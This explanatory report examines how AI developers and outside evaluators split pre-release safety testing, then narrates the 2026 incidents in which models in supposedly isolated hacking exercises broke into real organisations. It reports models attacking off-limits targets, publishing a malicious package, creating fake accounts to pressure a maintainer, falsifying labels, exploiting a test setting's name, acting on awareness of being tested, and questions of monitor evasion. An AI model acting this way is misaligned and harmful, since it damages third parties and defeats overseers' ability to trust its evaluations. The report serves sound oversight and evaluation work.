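# How AI developers and external evaluators divide safety checks

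## Who checks an AI model, and what each party is asked to check

AI developers, the companies that train models and decide on their release, test large models before releasing them. So do a small number of external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices. The tests cover whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it refuses when it should, whether it follows its instructions, and whether a thief could copy it. Most of what the public knows about how developers and evaluators divide this work comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and their results.

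Buying a used car illustrates the basic terms. A property is one specific thing that must be true for the car to be safe, such as "the brakes work." A check is an activity that could show the property to be false. Braking hard on an empty road is a check, but looking at the brake discs hardly counts, since they can be shiny even if a brake line leaks. A buyer who simply accepts the seller's statement that a garage tested the brakes last month is practising reliance, which means accepting a property as true because another party says it has checked it. Reliance is not wrong in itself, and a second test costs money. An independent check uses its own evidence and method, and whoever carries it out does not answer to the party under examination. The buyer could get one by hiring a mechanic who drives the car and brings her own gauges. The check would not be independent if she only read the garage's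 receipt, or if she worked for the seller and so had a reason to overlook faults.

### The parties

The developer's own evaluation teams do most of the testing. They can start during training, they know how the company built the model, and they can test versions that few outsiders ever use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, consists mostly of OpenAI's own results, and some sections also include outside results.

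A company may also have an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a department that reviews governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks normally have one, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance at AI developers covers company-wide controls or compliance with the developer's own safety framework.

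They divide what such a department could examine into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour and whether filters reliably block harmful output. The system level covers access controls, logging, incident response and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Governance audits examine who may approve a release and who may override a refusal. They estimate that findings about the model go out of date fastest, because new versions and new ways of tricking them keep appearing, and that these findings also cost the most and can delay a release. Findings about governance last longest and cost least. Yet the outside testing Gomez and colleagues describe is almost entirely at the model level, and even a flawless model-level audit would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

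Internal audit can be an independent check on the safety team's work, since the auditor answers to the board and not to that team, but it can't independently check the company's conduct as a whole, because the board is part of the company. Gomez and colleagues favour bringing in outside specialists under an internal chief audit executive because this arrangement is flexible. It reduces the independence problem but doesn't remove it. A fully outsourced team would look more independent but would spread sensitive information further.

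Developers also turn to specialist evaluators outside the company. Irregular, a security lab, measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. SecureBio, a non-profit, measures their capabilities in dangerous biology. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, METR for the ability to work for long stretches without human help, and Gray Swan for weaknesses that let an attacker hijack an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do similar work. OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, lists UK AISI, CAISI and Irregular as outside testers of cyber capability.

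Auditors would examine the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It would cover models the company uses only internally, how it protects its data, and how it makes safety decisions. Much of this is still a proposal, including the graded assurance levels that would show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

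### A release in order

Developers usually begin with capability tests, which measure what malicious users could do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process in which a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must add safeguards and then test them.

OpenAI measured Astra's biological skill with laboratory questions and with prediction tasks on unpublished experimental data. SecureBio ran its own evaluations, some on a version of the model with its biological refusals removed. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used public and private benchmarks and its own experts, while Irregular ran three suites of hacking challenges.

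OpenAI's and Irregular's cyber tests gave different results on whether Astra could attack hardened systems. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a browser and an operating-system kernel, and intervened only for safety and validation. Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some production protections, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. It also broke a hardened kernel. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on the main suite, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results may both be right, since the targets were probably different and OpenAI allowed up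 to 64 helper agents. But OpenAI's finding was the more alarming one on the point that decides the rating, so outside tests are not always stricter than the developer's own.

OpenAI also tests whether a model could speed up AI research. Its card for Astra includes five evaluations of this and names no outside tester in that section. Anthropic had an outside tester, METR, for a comparable question. It wrote in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that METR's results were consistent with its own conclusion about automated AI research.

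Safeguard tests check whether refusals and filters hold when someone tries to get around them. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's own tests of harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations, including a new suite on election integrity. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its consumer site improved the model's behaviour compared with the bare programming interface, so whether the model refuses depends on which product is tested. For Astra, OpenAI and Gray Swan both tested resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. OpenAI's automated attacks failed 99.79% of the time, averaged over single queries. Gray Swan used 1,810 curated attacks to estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. Gray Swan's result looks much worse partly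 because it allows for repeated attempts.

A second checker may also be unable to complete its tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed the safeguards, and everyone else relied on that single check.

Alignment tests examine whether a model breaks its instructions when doing so could help it complete a task. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking puzzles and placed a vulnerable service nearby that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. UK AISI built simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet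 access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly forbade it. Everything outside the model was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so UK AISI is unsure how far the result applies to real systems. Still, the two tests address much the same question, and OpenAI's result alone would have left readers too reassured.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested.

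A related set of tests concerns whether a second system can detect misbehavior by reading the model's written reasoning. Both OpenAI and UK AISI found that Astra can shape its reasoning on request far better than its predecessor. In UK AISI's test, Astra obeyed a constraint on its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only OpenAI tested whether Astra can evade monitors, which is a separate property. UK AISI stated that it had not tested this and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. A reader who sees both names under the heading "monitorability" could easily think that both organizations tested evasion.

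Security covers protecting the model's weights and isolating test environments. OpenAI reports that it encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them, and that it paused internal work that did not meet its new controls. Gomez and colleagues write that outside assurance of security tends to come from general certificates such as ISO and SOC 2 rather than from the specialists who test models. It is less clear who checks isolation. According to OpenAI's card, Irregular reported that it tested Astra in environments without public internet access, but the section doesn't mention OpenAI or anyone else verifying this.

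After a model is released, the developer is almost alone in monitoring how it behaves, because only the developer has the usage data. OpenAI runs a system that checks all external use of Astra involving tools for misaligned behaviour. Outsiders can keep testing through the public interface, but they see less. On long simulated cyber tasks, UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, and warned that this could undermine monitoring that depends on them.

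The table breaks these accounts down by property and counts the checkers. The outside result in the Opus 5 row comes from thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 5*, which reproduces UK AISI's judgement alongside Anthropic's own tests. "None named" means that the card's section on that subject names no checker, though parties may have run unpublished tests.

| Property | Model | Developer's check | Outside check | On record |
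|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological skill is no higher than reported | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: question sets, prediction tasks | SecureBio | Two |
| Cyber skill is no higher than reported | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: benchmarks, expert-led tests | Irregular | Two |
| Cyber skill is no higher than reported | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic: tests of finding and exploiting flaws | UK AISI, as thezvi reports | Two |
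| Skill at AI research is no higher than reported | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic: assessment under its own policy | METR | Two |
| Skill at AI research is no higher than reported | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: five evaluations | None named | One |
| The agent resists hidden instructions | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: automated attacks | Gray Swan | Two |
| Final safeguards stop cyber misuse | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI: its own attack campaigns | UK AISI could not verify, as Transformer reports | One |
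| The model stays within its assignment | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: planted bait, simulated deployment | UK AISI | Two |
| Monitors catch a model that tries to evade them | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: prompted sabotage | UK AISI did not test this | One |
| Answers suit users under 18 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: six categories of hard cases | None named | One |
| Irregular's test machines cannot reach the internet | GPT-6 Astra | None named | Irregular's statement, with no test described | None |
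| One user's agents do not contact each other unasked in the same coding tool | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI states that its measurements miss this | None named | None |

The last row is unusual because the gap in the measurements accompanies a known problem. OpenAI had already noticed the behaviour in internal testing, and it openly acknowledges both the problem and the gap. Readers could easily overlook the row above it, because a sentence in a system card looks like a result even when it only reports what someone said.

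Some outside coverage also varies from model to model. The GPT-5.5 card lists three outside parties under cyber capability, while the Astra card lists one, although Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in that field. UK AISI mentions in passing that it ran its own cyber evaluations, so the published list may be incomplete. The outside evaluators for alignment change less. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, has sections on outside testing by UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs.

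### What an outside check is for

When a table lists two checkers for a model, the arrangement can differ depending on what the developer asked the outside evaluator to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions.

Confirmation means examining the developer's work. The external evaluator may re-run some of the developer's tests, typically those whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. It may review the method, for instance by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or it may follow the whole argument from test results to release decision and look for weak steps. The Forum uses "robustness" to mean investigating the same question with a different method chosen by the evaluator, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer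 lacks.

Each kind of check requires a different degree of reliance on the developer. An outsider who confirms a developer's findings relies on the developer for nearly everything, including the questions, the scoring, and often the results. The Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test, and that a review of documents shows the intended design, not the working system. Re-running a test reduces that reliance, but any flaw in the questions remains.

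An external evaluator that uses a separate method relies on the developer for much less, mainly the right version of the model and enough time and access to study it. UK AISI's simulated attacks on open-source projects are a fair example. The results could contradict those of OpenAI's bait experiment because the two tests had so little in common.

With supplementation, it is the developer that relies on the outside party. A developer without virologists can hardly redo a virologist's test, so it accepts the result, and the outside party's check is the only one. This is easy to mistake for a second check, and one organisation can play both roles for the same model. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, and the model answered 55.78% correctly. SecureBio also ran its own virology test and reported 57.8%, excluding questions that the model refused. The similar scores are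 some evidence that both tests were run properly, but much weaker evidence that such questions measure what matters, because SecureBio was responsible for the questions in both.

The Forum and its critics disagree about how much outsiders should see. The Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal ones but cannot replace them, and that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary. For models far from any dangerous threshold, it thinks that confirming selected results may be enough. Its members are the companies that would have to give access, so they have an interest in limiting it. Still, the Forum seems right that outside assessments complement internal ones, since OpenAI's browser experiment was done internally. Brundage and colleagues distrust arrangements in which companies assess themselves, and ask for much deeper access, including to staff and records of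 decisions. The Forum's minimum may suffice for an outsider who attacks a finished model. It seems too little for one who is asked to confirm a company's results, because a reviewer who sees only selected documents cannot tell what was left out.

### Public bodies or private firms

Governments could do some of the external checks and private organisations could do others. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), looked for a rule in how nine existing inspection regimes divide such work, including those for aviation, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio equipment and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the inspecting where the possible harm was severe and poorly understood, where verification was costly and the information sensitive, and where there were few companies to inspect. Private parties do most of the inspection of radio equipment because the devices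 are numerous and rarely hurt anyone.

Stein and colleagues propose three steps for choosing an auditor. The first is to assess how critical the audit is, the second is to identify who has or could efficiently build the necessary staff, skills and access, and the third is to pick the auditor whose strengths fit. For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should have a direct role in the most sensitive model tests, those that require access to the model's internals or special tooling around it. Private auditors under public oversight would handle governance audits, most security audits, and "black-box" tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff for its share.

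The study describes who inspects in each industry but does not measure how well the inspections work, as its authors acknowledge. Regulators are heavily involved in aviation, for example, but this does not prove that aviation would be worse off without them. AI practice also differs from the proposal. Irregular, a private lab, uses Astra to search for unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases, and a non-profit has the version without biological refusals. These tests are among the most critical by the criteria of Stein and colleagues.

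Brundage and colleagues would keep a large role for private auditors even when they have deep access, partly to avoid depending on governments for all the expertise and speed. They would also add a body to supervise the auditors. Both camps want public oversight of private work, and they disagree mostly about who should handle the most dangerous material. The GPT-5.5 case suggests that this choice may matter less than either side hopes, since UK AISI had the public mandate and the expertise but still could not verify the final safeguards.

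### Specialise or duplicate

In all these arrangements, the parties can either divide the properties among themselves, so that each property has one competent checker, or check the same property twice.

The case for dividing safety checks is mostly that expertise, access and time are scarce. The Forum notes that few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Access is also risky, because each additional organisation that holds a version of a model without refusals is another place from which it could leak. If Apollo has three days for testing and spends one repeating OpenAI's tests, it has a third less time to look where OpenAI did not. The Forum therefore recommends telling outside attackers about known weaknesses so that they do not waste effort finding them again.

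When only one party runs each check, that check has to work, and checks go wrong more often than one might expect. OpenAI's card for Astra alone contains several examples. OpenAI corrected the model's health scores 19 days after publication because an evaluation had been misconfigured. It also replaced the public grading program of one cyber benchmark after finding it inadequate. In a protein-binding test, some interim versions of the model worked out how many right answers each question had because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". In a cyber benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different known one and still received credit.

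In these examples, OpenAI caught at least three of the four errors itself, mostly by reading what the model had done, so one careful checker can be effective. But OpenAI could only catch errors it looked for, and in the bait case, where its own experiment tested a narrower question, UK AISI had to show what that experiment didn't cover. A sensible rule of thumb would be to use a second checker where a mistake could change the release decision and rely on one elsewhere. Stein and colleagues suggest something similar based on how critical the audit is, and the Forum does so based on how close the model is to a threshold.

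Any such division assumes that the parties know where their shares end, but they do not always know. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes a case in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left test systems with live internet access. Leaving a property to one checker is a risk taken knowingly, and a property that everyone knows to be unchecked is at least a visible gap. When each side believes the other has checked a property, it may go unchecked without either side noticing.

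## The 2026 test-environment breaches: a check neither party made

In the first half of 2026, AI models taking part in hacking exercises broke into real organisations. Irregular, a security lab that tests models for several developers, provided the exercises, and every target should have been fictional. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but the machines had it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have each confirmed that at least one of their models was involved.

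The test machine was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but it wasn't. Apparently nobody checked, although this is unusually easy to do, since anyone with access to the machine can try to open a public web page from it. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic and Irregular, which both have reputations to protect, so the differences between their accounts deserve as much attention as the points of agreement.

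### What Anthropic found

The exercises were capture-the-flag tests, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The fullest early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Irregular had built the environment and, in at least one exercise, chosen the name of the fictional target. Anthropic supplied the prompt, in which it told Claude that everything was a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic also ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its public products, to measure their unfiltered capabilities. Containment therefore depended mostly on the machines being sealed.

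Anthropic checked its own evaluations for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. At the time of writing, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

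The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems. Four of the six involved Claude Opus 4.7 and hit the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. The model got into a database there with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model failed to reach its fictional target and broke into an unrelated company's application instead. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

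Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) later added a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs and moved the earliest known case from April to January.

Anthropic had missed the January case because of how it selected transcripts in July. Using a search by AI agents, it looked at runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, but the search left out a group of runs that also turned out to be connected. Staff came across these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator. The July review therefore seems to have partly repeated the original mistake of relying on a belief about which machines were online. Anthropic then searched much more widely, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, for signs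 such as public web addresses. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### The checks that would have caught it

In its July account, Anthropic named several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from August, adds a check on the names of fictional companies. The table shows who could have made each check and whether either company has said whose job it was. The last row comes from a rule Anthropic introduced afterwards.

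| Check | Who could have made it | Anthropic on whose job it was | Irregular on whose job it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every path to the internet before the first run | Irregular, as builder; Anthropic, in a trial run | Would have helped; names no owner | Promises new setup protocols; names no owner |
| Monitor the runs live | Either | Would have helped; names no owner | Wants better tools; names no owner |
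| Review transcripts and network logs afterwards | Either | Both companies could have done more | Is expanding manual review; names no owner |
| Search for real domains that match fictional names | Irregular, which chose the name; Anthropic could have repeated it | Says only that Irregular chose the name | Its own job; it made the check and missed the domain |
| Confirm that the model can reach its intended target | Either | Names no owner in July; asks partners to do it since August | Does not mention it |

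Testing the access paths would have been the easiest of these checks and the most decisive. A single test request from an affected machine would have exposed the open connection before any model started work. Irregular points out that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but that figure counts break-ins, which required both an open connection and a model that used it. The connection was presumably open in a far larger share of runs, so the fault was probably easier to detect than that rate suggests. Irregular varies the settings between experiments, so one request might not have covered them all, which is a reason to test each configuration.

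Live monitoring is harder, and Irregular's explanation is reasonable. The logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks because the model is assigned to attack, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything. The break-ins also tended to come late, often hundreds of steps into a run. These problems make it hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one by reading what the model did. They matter less when monitoring network traffic, because if an environment is supposed to have no internet connection, any successful contact with a public address is a sign of trouble, whatever the model was trying to do.

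Anthropic's later experiments also support checking the network. It found that some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI case, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated and the monitors treated this as true. But its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

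Anthropic has conceded that it did too little to review transcripts after the runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it wrote that its monitoring work that year had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, and a sample will usually miss six runs in 141,006. It also wrote that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, but someone else had configured the environments in these cases.

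Unlike the other checks, the name check had an owner, Irregular, which carried it out. Irregular normally searches for a fictional company's name to make sure that no real company or website uses it. This time the search missed the real company's obscure domain, which shows that a check can fail even when it has an owner. Irregular now wants to repeat the search before every run, since people keep registering new domains. A better search would have prevented Opus 4.7's attack on the company, but not the PyPI package incident or the research model's break-in, neither of which involved a shared name.

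Either company could have confirmed that the exercises were solvable. Anthropic's July list doesn't include this check, shown in the last row, but its own descriptions suggest it. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it found the real company, and the research model couldn't reach its target at all. A model trained to persist is likely to try something else when it can't finish the task as designed.

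Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has said who should have tested the connection. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a commendable attitude to repairs, but it leaves unclear what the two companies had agreed beforehand. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests the old process was inadequate.

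### Where the two accounts differ

Anthropic describes the cause as both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding means that two parties had different ideas about the setup, whereas a misconfiguration could be an unintended technical error. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until late July, and Irregular wrote that access had become available unintentionally. These statements count against one possible explanation, that Irregular deliberately left a connection open in one kind of exercise while Anthropic assumed every exercise was sealed. Irregular does say that it sometimes needs controlled internet access to make its tests more realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

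It is well established that neither company properly tested the connection, but it is an inference that each failed to do so because it trusted the other. Trust seems the most likely explanation for Anthropic's failure, because Anthropic put a statement about Irregular's machines into its own prompt. There is less evidence about Irregular, and an oversight under time pressure would explain its failure equally well.

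Irregular describes considerable time pressure. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to evaluate a new model, and in that time it runs at least thousands of simulations on that model and at least one older model for comparison. Such deadlines could easily leave too little time for a careful review of logs. They are a weaker excuse for skipping the connection test, which would have taken minutes. The January case also suggests that the problem went beyond any single rushed evaluation.

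The companies also disagree about how much went wrong. Irregular says there was one underlying issue, from a single evaluation scenario, and that the later disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular's detailed description fits the exercise with the colliding name, which accounts for four of Anthropic's seven runs. Irregular also mentions one other instance, in which a model strayed to a similarly named site and found publicly posted credentials, but it doesn't explain the PyPI package.

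The accounts would be consistent if "one issue" meant one faulty network setting that several scenarios shared, but that isn't what Irregular wrote. One faulty scenario could be bad luck, but several connected scenarios, with break-ins from January onwards, would mean that nobody was routinely testing connections. Anthropic's version deserves more weight because it is far more specific, and because the company published its fourth incident even though doing so made its own first review somewhat less credible.

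The two companies' figures for how often breaches happened are compatible, though they measure different things. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500 across its cyber evaluations broadly, while Irregular's "fewer than 1 in 10,000" refers to its own advanced simulations. Neither rate is very reassuring when a company runs thousands of simulations before each release.

Anthropic changed its mind about the models' behaviour. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had been told there was no internet and appeared to believe it. Irregular similarly argued that the site in the name collision was so poorly protected that the break-in showed nothing notable about any particular model. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers replayed parts of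 the PyPI run and edited the evidence to make the real internet more obvious, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The September account also describes the Opus 4.7 case more harshly, as a bulk download of user data with some records deleted. The open connection was still a necessary cause, and Anthropic maintains that isolated machines would have prevented all four incidents. But the models mostly could not be relied on as a second safeguard that would notice a faulty environment and stop.

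### Questions that Irregular did not answer

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, published on 7 August by the security news site The Record, Martin (2026) reported asking Irregular whether the publicly known companies were the only ones affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and they could not go into further details. The spokesperson called the known incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or break-ins not yet made public.

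Martin also objected to Irregular's wording. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or done anything sophisticated, while Anthropic had described Mythos 5 going to "extensive lengths" to publish its package. Both descriptions can be true, because the model did not need to defeat any barrier to get online but was very persistent once it was there. Irregular's wording is accurate about its own environment but omits the persistence that alarmed people.

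Irregular said in August that the fault was fixed before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, that the affected parties had been told, and that there was no evidence of any breach of a customer's own systems or data. It did not name the customers or say how many there were. Irregular wrote in one place that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, and in another that it had waited to let some of the relevant parties finish their disclosures. The second explanation fits better, because Google's involvement became public only in September.

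Irregular may well have owed its clients confidentiality, so it may not have been free to answer Martin's question. But Martin was right to ask, and the answer turned out to be that there was at least one more.

### One supplier, four developers

The fault affected four companies because Irregular used the same testing environment for more than one customer. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. The details were nearly identical to those of Anthropic's case. OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Meta confirmed its own case the same week.

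Google was the last of the four developers to confirm a breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that it did so in mid-September, saying that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems during tests in May. Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue, and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says that it was the one that told Irregular. If that is right, the other three developers learned of the fault because Anthropic had searched its own transcripts, which it did only because of an unrelated accident at OpenAI.

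For seven weeks, the incidents looked to the public like a series of separate breakouts. Constantin argues that this changed the meaning of the story, because four companies losing control of four models would point to what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment points to how a supplier was managed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly treats Anthropic's September findings as a problem in the evaluation supply chain.

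This reading is mostly right about the cause, but it is too generous to the developers if it suggests that only the supplier failed. Each developer was running a model with lowered safeguards on someone else's machines, and a connection test by any one of them could have exposed the fault for all four. The reading is also a little too generous to the models, given what Anthropic found about Mythos 5.

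The Next Web also notes that legal duties to report an incident start when a company knows about it, and Anthropic learned of its January break-in only in August. A missing check therefore delays both the repair and the warning to victims. None of the organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had discovered the intrusion themselves.

Since then, Anthropic has set conditions for partners who test its models with reduced safeguards, including a test of the isolation before every evaluation. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. Its card for GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, still cites only Irregular's statement that the test machines were isolated, though OpenAI may have verified this privately.

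### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI also had an incident that month. Its internet access was deliberate, unlike in the Irregular cases that press reports often list alongside it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with the open internet available and some safety filters off to find out what malicious users could do with the models. According to OpenAI, the connection also let agents download their own tools, as a human attacker would.

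UK AISI ran the evaluation 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, according to the institute, as quoted by Cyber Daily, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

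The problem in this case was what the agents were allowed to do with their internet connection, not a mistake about the connection itself. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that UK AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards and the lack of any explicit statement of what the agents must not do online. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for the open internet.

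UK AISI also noticed its problem much faster. The evaluation began on 25 July, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The fault at Irregular went unnoticed for months. It probably helped that UK AISI ran both the environment and the monitoring itself, without relying on a second party, but it also had far more to notice, because agents misbehaved in about 1 in 12 of its runs. The comparison does support monitoring network traffic. UK AISI caught its agents through their data transfers even though some internet traffic was normal in that test. The same signal should have been even clearer at Irregular, where the tests were not supposed to produce any internet traffic.

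Having one responsible party did not prevent the incident, however. UK AISI knew which risk it was taking, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the behaviour reached a severity the institute had not anticipated. Anthropic and Irregular, by contrast, did not know they were taking a risk.

The institute has since changed its approach. AISI (2026) wrote on 23 October that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute has decided to run future evaluations without internet access. This makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic, and realism was why both UK AISI and Irregular had wanted a live connection.

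The UK researchers have also given a reason for the stricter rule. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The UK researchers ran their experiments in simulations, and a model that suspects this might behave worse than it would in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues think evaluators should still treat such behaviour as important evidence, because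 models often give invalid reasons for concluding that nothing is real.

### What has come out since

Other evaluators have begun checking their own records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's initial scan missed a case.

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including both developers and contractors. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance as advising these organisations to assess the risks before an evaluation starts and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit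 misconfigurations. If Anthropic and Irregular had planned on that basis, they would have found it difficult to justify leaving the connection untested.

More companies have also reported incidents. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents, but does not connect that case to Irregular.

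Two documents that could settle the open questions appear to be unpublished as of early November 2026. One is a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, which Irregular promised in August and intended to use to discuss standards for internet access. The other is METR's independent investigation of the Anthropic incidents. METR published a large report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns the company's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

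By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for that investigation to run for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can talk to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information with it. Anthropic mentions no comparable access to Irregular's staff or records. METR may therefore be able to establish what Anthropic believed about the test machines and who there was supposed to verify it, but not be able to establish the same about Irregular, which built them.

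## Why two separate checks can miss the same flaw

Nobody tested the connection on Irregular's machines, and the obvious remedy is to test it. But two parties can also each check competently, without consulting each other, and both miss the same flaw. The more common these shared misses are, the less a second check adds, and they are usually more common than the product of the two miss rates.

### The probability of a shared miss

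If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws, together they miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second checker is no more likely to miss a flaw when the first has missed it.

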